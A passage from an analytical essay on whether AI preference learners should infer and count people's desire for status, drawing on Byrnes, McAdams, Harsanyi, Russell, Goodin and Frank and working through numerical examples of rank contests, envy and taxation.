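Approval doesn't cover everything people call status. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes describes a separate drive to feel feared, which could make someone seek power over people who dislike him. An approval term would also miss an employee's unhappiness at learning that her colleagues earn more, if nobody else knows she has found out.

Byrnes's case rests mainly on everyday observation and a proposed brain circuit. He says in the comments on his post that the neuron groups he has in mind are not yet known to science. A reader objected that a wish for approval can't explain why people first began to punish norm-breakers, since punishing earns approval only once people recognize it as a sign of good values. Byrnes's reply makes the theory more plausible but also more flexible by adding an earlier stage, in which people get angry when others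 make their lives worse, and observers learn to read that anger as a sign of what the angry person values.

A preference learner needn't assume in advance whether people want rank or approval, because researchers can vary the two separately. A charity could privately tell one group of donors how their gifts rank, tell a second group's friends only that the donors gave, do both for a third group, and do neither for a fourth. If the private ranking changed what people gave, a term for approval alone probably wouldn't explain their choices, though some donors might still be seeking approval because they imagine their friends seeing the ranking.

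### What the correction costs

The corrected learner needs more data. With 100 private and 100 public requests, the 95 percent interval for the image term of 1.25 runs from about 0.7 to 1.8, which is enough to establish that the audience matters to the group. With ten choices of each kind from one person, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.1, which is too wide to establish whether she cares about her image at all. The learner would have to rely on the average for people like her.

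The learner also has to record who was watching, which means collecting information about friends, family and colleagues who may not have agreed to it. Keeping this record can change behaviour, because people who know that a company keeps a list of their choices and companions are no longer choosing in private.

Even with accurate estimates of private preference and the wish for esteem, a learner may need to know how many people donate at the start to predict how many will eventually donate. Suppose the private log odds of donating are −3, and being seen adds an image term of six times the share who donate, because refusing looks worse the more unusual it is. In private, about 5 percent donate. In public, there are two stable outcomes, and the share moves to 7 percent if it starts below half or to 93 percent if it starts above half.

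Finally, a learner that models status wrongly can make worse predictions than one that ignores it. Suppose the charity made its public requests at a dinner, after a moving talk about its work, and the talk explains the whole rise from 30 to 60 percent. The corrected learner would attribute the rise to the audience and predict that 30 percent of the guests would donate in private afterwards, when in fact 60 percent would. The pooled learner, which ignores audiences, would predict 45 percent and be half as far off. The charity could avoid this mistake by giving the talk to everyone and then choosing at random whom to ask in private.

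## Should a preference for status count once it has been inferred?

Suppose a learner has overcome these difficulties and knows how much a man values a large house for its space and how much he values it for being larger than his neighbours' houses. Someone still has to decide whether his pleasure in outdoing the neighbours is a reason to help him get one. More data can't settle that, but arithmetic can show when the decision matters.

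### Ten people and 55 points

Suppose ten people get between 1 and 10 points of well-being according to their rank, with 10 for first place. The total is 55. If the person in last place moves to first, everyone else drops one place and the total is still 55. Changes in rank leave the total the same for any fixed set of prizes, even 100 points for first place and nothing for the rest, because exactly one person fills each place.

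Now suppose each of the ten gives up 2 points trying to rise, and their efforts cancel out, leaving the ranking unchanged. A planner who adds up well-being would want to stop the contest, whether or not the pleasure of rank counts. Stopping it raises the total from 35 to 55 if that pleasure counts, and from −20 to 0 if it doesn't.

This result depends on what people want from rank. The legal scholar McAdams lists six possible desires in *Relative Preferences*: to come first, to lead the others by as much as possible, to avoid coming last, to be well ahead of whoever is last, to have at least the average, and to fall short of the average by as little as possible. Only one person can come first. But if all ten own the same house, each has the average, so people who want only to avoid falling below it can all be satisfied at once.

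The result also assumes that everyone cares about rank equally. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen gives the example of Ana and Ben, who both want to lead their political party, though Ana wants it much more. If she wins, she might gain 5 points of well-being while he loses only 1. In another pair, the loser might lose 10. Drissen traces the belief that such contests are always zero-sum to the two meanings of "positional good". Hirsch's positional goods are in fixed supply, so one more for me is one fewer for you. The term also covers goods whose value depends on what others have, and the gains and losses in that value needn't balance. Drissen proposes calling these competitions "win-lose".

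Suppose five of the ten people care twice as much about rank as the other five, so each place is worth double to them. The total is 95 if the five who care more take the top places and 70 if they take the bottom ones. Drawing lots would give 82.5 on average. A contest might put those five at the top, since they would try hardest, but it improves on the lottery only if people lose a total of less than 12.5 points by competing. If each of the ten loses 2 points, the total loss is 20.

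To use these figures, a planner has to know that a place is worth twice as much to one person as to another. Choices can't establish this, since they show only how each person ranks their own options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons always need a further moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply.

The balance of gains and losses matters even more to prioritarians, who give extra weight to the well-being of the badly off. Suppose someone who is well off wins a contest against someone who is not, and the loser's well-being counts double. Any such contest with equal gains and losses does more harm than good. If the winner gains 5 and the loser loses 5, for example, the weighted total is 5 − 10 = −5. But if the loser loses only 1, the total is 5 − 2 = 3, and the contest is worthwhile. Drissen adds that losses can be much larger than gains, as when wealthy families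 compete for bigger houses and drive up prices until poorer people have to leave the neighbourhood.

### More than one ladder

People can also compete in different rankings. If five of the ten care only about their rank at chess and the others only about their rank at singing, each group can take the top five places in the ranking it cares about. Each group gets 40 points, for a total of 80 instead of 55. With ten separate rankings, everybody could come first in the one that mattered to them.

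These gains require people to accept lower places in rankings they don't care about. Being first may also feel less impressive when there are hundreds of rankings. And some rankings are hard to ignore, such as wealth when it determines whose children get into good schools.

McAdams reports a more pessimistic idea that Robert Nozick called the conservation of envy. Nozick suggested that if society made everyone equally rich, people would compare their looks or talents more intensely and envy each other as much as before. He offered this as a psychological principle, not a measured result. If it is right, creating new rankings may not help much either, because people will keep looking for the ones in which they do badly.

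### Envy and the fear of falling behind

Suppose an inventor earns an extra $1,000 without making anyone poorer. Ten neighbours dislike seeing her get ahead, and each would pay $110 to reverse her gain. If every preference counts equally, dollar for dollar, her success makes society worse off by $100. Economists ordinarily treat a change that makes someone richer and nobody poorer as an improvement. McAdams quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who points out that this requires assuming either that nobody minds or that those who mind deserve no sympathy, because envy is bad.

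The economist John Harsanyi took the second view in 1977. As a utilitarian, he thought society should satisfy people's preferences, but he excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. On his view, the neighbours' $1,100 doesn't count.

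McAdams argues that most concern for relative position isn't envy. Suppose a woman's colleague gets a promotion. If she would simply like one too, she covets it. On the account McAdams adopts, coveting becomes envy only when her self-esteem is also threatened and she responds in a socially inappropriate way, such as telling people he didn't deserve it. If she accepts that he earned it and feels ashamed of being left behind, she isn't envious. A senior manager who resents having a new equal isn't envious either, because she wants to keep a position, not obtain one.

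A rule that excludes only envy would therefore still count most of the preferences economists have tried to measure. Excluding all of them would be harsh. Adam Smith counted as necessities both what people need to survive and whatever they would be publicly ashamed to lack. A poor man who can't afford decent clothes for a job interview suffers because of what other people wear, and his distress seems a good reason to help him.

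McAdams accepts that satisfying a preference for relative position is good, and objects only to the waste when people compete for it. He suggests that laws against discrimination can reduce wasteful competition for status between groups. But if one group enjoyed its superiority more than the other group suffered from it, and discrimination took few resources to maintain, counting every preference would favour discrimination. Harsanyi could reject discrimination without weighing the pleasure against the suffering, provided he treated the wish for superiority as antisocial.

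Another common objection is that other people's envy can't justify restricting anyone's liberty. It applies well to the inventor, who never agreed to give up her earnings. It applies less well to Smith and Jones, the workers in Frank and Sunstein's example. A rule that made them take safer jobs would leave both better off, even if neither resented the other.

### Pride and envy in a machine's calculation

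Stuart Russell considers the same problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about designing machines that serve human preferences. Let a and b measure how well Alice and Bob are doing, leaving aside their feelings about each other. Russell writes Alice's utility as

a + C·b − E·(b − a) + P·(a − b)

where C is how much she cares about Bob, E is her envy and P is her pride. Collecting terms gives

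(1 + E + P)·a + (C − E − P)·b

Like sadism, envy and pride reduce the value Alice places on Bob's well-being. Russell follows Harsanyi in thinking that machines could reasonably disregard sadism, but he points out that envy and pride are far more common.

A numerical example shows what disregarding them would involve. Suppose C is 0 and both E and P are 0.2, so that Alice's utility is 1.4·a − 0.4·b. Bob cares only about his own well-being, so his utility is b. A machine that adds the two utilities would give Alice's well-being a weight of 1.4 and Bob's a weight of 0.6.

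| What the machine does | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every preference | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Ignores only Alice's dislike of Bob's success | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Removes envy and pride completely | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the machine counts everything, it will give one unit of well-being to Alice rather than two to Bob. Deleting only the negative term still favours Alice, because her pride has also increased the weight on her own success. To treat them equally, the machine has to remove both effects.

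If Bob were just as proud and envious as Alice, counting everything would give each of them a weight of 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. They would get the same weight if the machine removed envy and pride, so the decision wouldn't matter. The same is true in the working-hours example, where everyone is alike. The best common working day is half the day whether or not the wish to consume more than others counts. The decision matters when some people care about status much more than others, because counting everything then rewards those who care most.

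The learner must also detect envy and pride before it can remove them. If Alice were fond of Bob too, with C at 0.4, her affection would exactly offset her envy and pride. Her utility would be 1.4·a, and she would choose as if she had no feelings about him.

### Cleaning up preferences before counting them

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1986 that preferences should be "laundered" before anyone adds them up. He distinguished this filtering from limiting the decisions that can result, as a bill of rights does. He argued that a theory based on respect for people's preferences can itself justify ignoring some of them. For example, if a man wishes he didn't mind what car his neighbour drives, ignoring his rivalry would respect what he wants on reflection.

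This avoids declaring the man's rivalry wicked, but someone has to find out which of his wishes he would endorse. Goodin thought people launder some of their own wishes when they have to defend them in public, but that is also when they have most reason to hide a concern for status. Respondents in the car survey that Bénabou and Tirole describe said status hardly mattered to them but mattered a great deal to their neighbours. A learner that asked them which motives to ignore might remove a wish they privately value but are embarrassed to admit.

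### Taxing the contest

Frank counts the preference for status but tries to remove the waste from competing for it. His progressive tax on spending would let people keep competing while spending less. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, quotes and criticizes his 2007 testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. Frank testified that if the tax led wealthy families to buy houses of 5,000 square feet instead of 8,000, and Porsche Boxsters instead of Ferraris, "no one would really be ...". He also described an "expenditure cascade", in which the houses of the very rich change what seems normal to the people just below them, whose houses then influence the next group down.

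The essay proposes a test in which only people with high incomes vote on whether to raise taxes on high incomes. If they care only about relative position, they should approve the increase, since it wouldn't change their rank and the revenue would buy something useful. The essay predicts that they would overwhelmingly reject it.

Such a defeat would refute the claim that nobody would be worse off, but not the view that status matters a lot. If the degree of positionality of income is 0.4, a tax that takes $10,000 from everyone hurts each person as much as being the only one to lose $6,000. A voter would reject the tax unless what it paid for was worth at least $6,000 to him. People do sometimes vote to leave a contest together, as most of the TikTok users did when Bursztyn and colleagues gave them the option.

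The Cato essay also questions whether people want things for status. Its author remembers longing for a Ford Mustang at 14, before anyone in his small Canadian town owned one. He also says he learned what a mobile phone could do by seeing other people use one. Frank's evidence for a cascade included the growth of the median new American house from 1,600 to more than 2,100 square feet between 1980 and 2001, while the median family's real income rose by less than 15 percent. But mortgage rates fell from 12.7 to 7 percent over the same period, so the same monthly payment on a 30-year mortgage could cover a loan more than 60 percent larger. Families could therefore have bought bigger houses without being influenced by other people's houses.

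The dispute about competition for top jobs is harder to settle. Frank compared aspiring hedge fund managers to prospectors in a crowded gold field, where a newcomer mostly finds gold that others would have found anyway. The essay replies that nobody owns that gold, whereas companies own their resources and have good reason to pay for talent. It quotes Frank's own remark that a slightly better chief executive can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large organization's annual profit.

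Each description could be true of some jobs. In the ten-person contest, the competitors spent 20 points and changed nothing. If their efforts also produced benefits worth 30 points to outsiders, the total would be 65, and stopping the contest would be a mistake. With outside benefits of 5, the total would be 40, and stopping it would still be right. Drissen suggests that competition to become a surgeon may benefit outsiders a lot, because patients get better care. A fund manager who only wins clients from a rival benefits outsiders much less.

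The essay's author says he avoids friends who care about relative income, and he recommends persuading people to care less about it instead of taxing them. Kashdan and Klein had argued in *Assume the Positional* (2006) that various mechanisms already limit the waste from status contests, and choosing one's company is a plausible one. It works when people differ, since someone who doesn't mind being the poorest in a group can join one with someone who enjoys being the richest. But if everyone minds equally, choosing friends can't put everyone ahead, because when one friend is ahead, the other is behind. Neighbours and colleagues are also harder to change than friends, since leaving them may mean giving up a good school or job.

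### Can a machine satisfy everyone who wants to be first?

Some writers on AI have argued that a machine built to give people what they want would fail if they want status. Giving everyone a fine car would be hard but possible. Giving everyone a finer car than anyone else has would be impossible, since raising one person lowers another. On this argument, the machine can't solve the problem by assuming that people really want something else, because some do want status for itself. It can't train them out of wanting it, because its purpose is to satisfy their values, not correct them. Giving everyone the sensation of high status wouldn't give them what they want either.

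It is impossible to satisfy everyone who wants to be first in the same ranking, but the people on McAdams's list who want only to keep up with the average can all be satisfied. Even when everyone wants to be first, a machine could do a lot of good by ending the wasteful part of the contest, which would raise the total from 35 to 55. Those who never win could still be healthier and safer than they are now. People could also persuade one another to enjoy activities in which everyone can succeed, without a machine altering their values.

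Much also depends on whether people want status for its own sake. The fact that they give up money for it doesn't prove that they do, because status can bring money and people sometimes give up status for money too. Asking them is no more reliable, since someone who says she has no interest in status may rise in her listeners' opinion by saying so. If people want status only as a means to something else, a machine could help them get that directly.

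### Rules for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant, for instance, respects the values of the person it helps and of other people. If an angry person wants to harm someone else, the assistant might try to dissuade her, and it might refuse if she asked it to do the harm.

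This approach has an advantage when people compete. Suppose a woman wants a job partly because she would enjoy outranking a former classmate who has also applied. An assistant that counted all her preferences might find value in spoiling his application. One that excluded her rivalry would have to work out how much the rivalry contributed to her interest in the job. An assistant that followed a standard for good assistance could help her write the best honest application she can and refuse to interfere with his, without having to measure her motive.

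Role standards are less useful when every individual act is harmless. An assistant that helps one customer buy the watch from the earlier example gives her what she asked for, and she is better off than she would be as the only person without one. If similar assistants help everyone, each buyer ends up 40 worse off than in a world without watches. A standard for dealing with one customer doesn't cover this effect, and an assistant that refused to sell watches would only make its own customer worse off. The remedy has to apply to all buyers, as Frank's tax would.

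Another question is who would agree on the standards, since people with high status may have more influence over which norms prevail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and suggest that it can be right to give extra weight to the people a decision is most likely to harm, or even to let them veto it. With status, this would mean listening especially to those at the bottom of a ranking, who may also know best what that is like.

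### Esteem without a loser

A post on Econlib (2005) argues that curbing people's lust for status matters more than curbing their lust for goods. It says that trade can leave everyone better off, whereas one person's gain in status typically leaves others worse off, and that people often deceive themselves into thinking they have a higher motive. An update to the post notes that the economist Tyler Cowen replied by citing Thomas More's argument that people's need for approval helps society.

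The two claims are compatible if one is about rank and the other about esteem. Ten colleagues can't all rank first, but each can think well of the other nine, and admiring one of them more doesn't require admiring another less. If people seek approval by giving blood or doing careful work, others benefit as well.

Esteem becomes a contest again when people want others to think they are better than average. The Red Cross experiments suggest that the total of pride and shame can then be positive or negative. But outsiders can gain even when it is negative, since publicity also led the Boston classmates to raise more for the Red Cross.

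Seeking esteem can also harm outsiders. Members of a gang may all gain esteem from one another by stealing, but their victims lose money and safety. A calculation limited to the esteem within the gang would leave those losses out.
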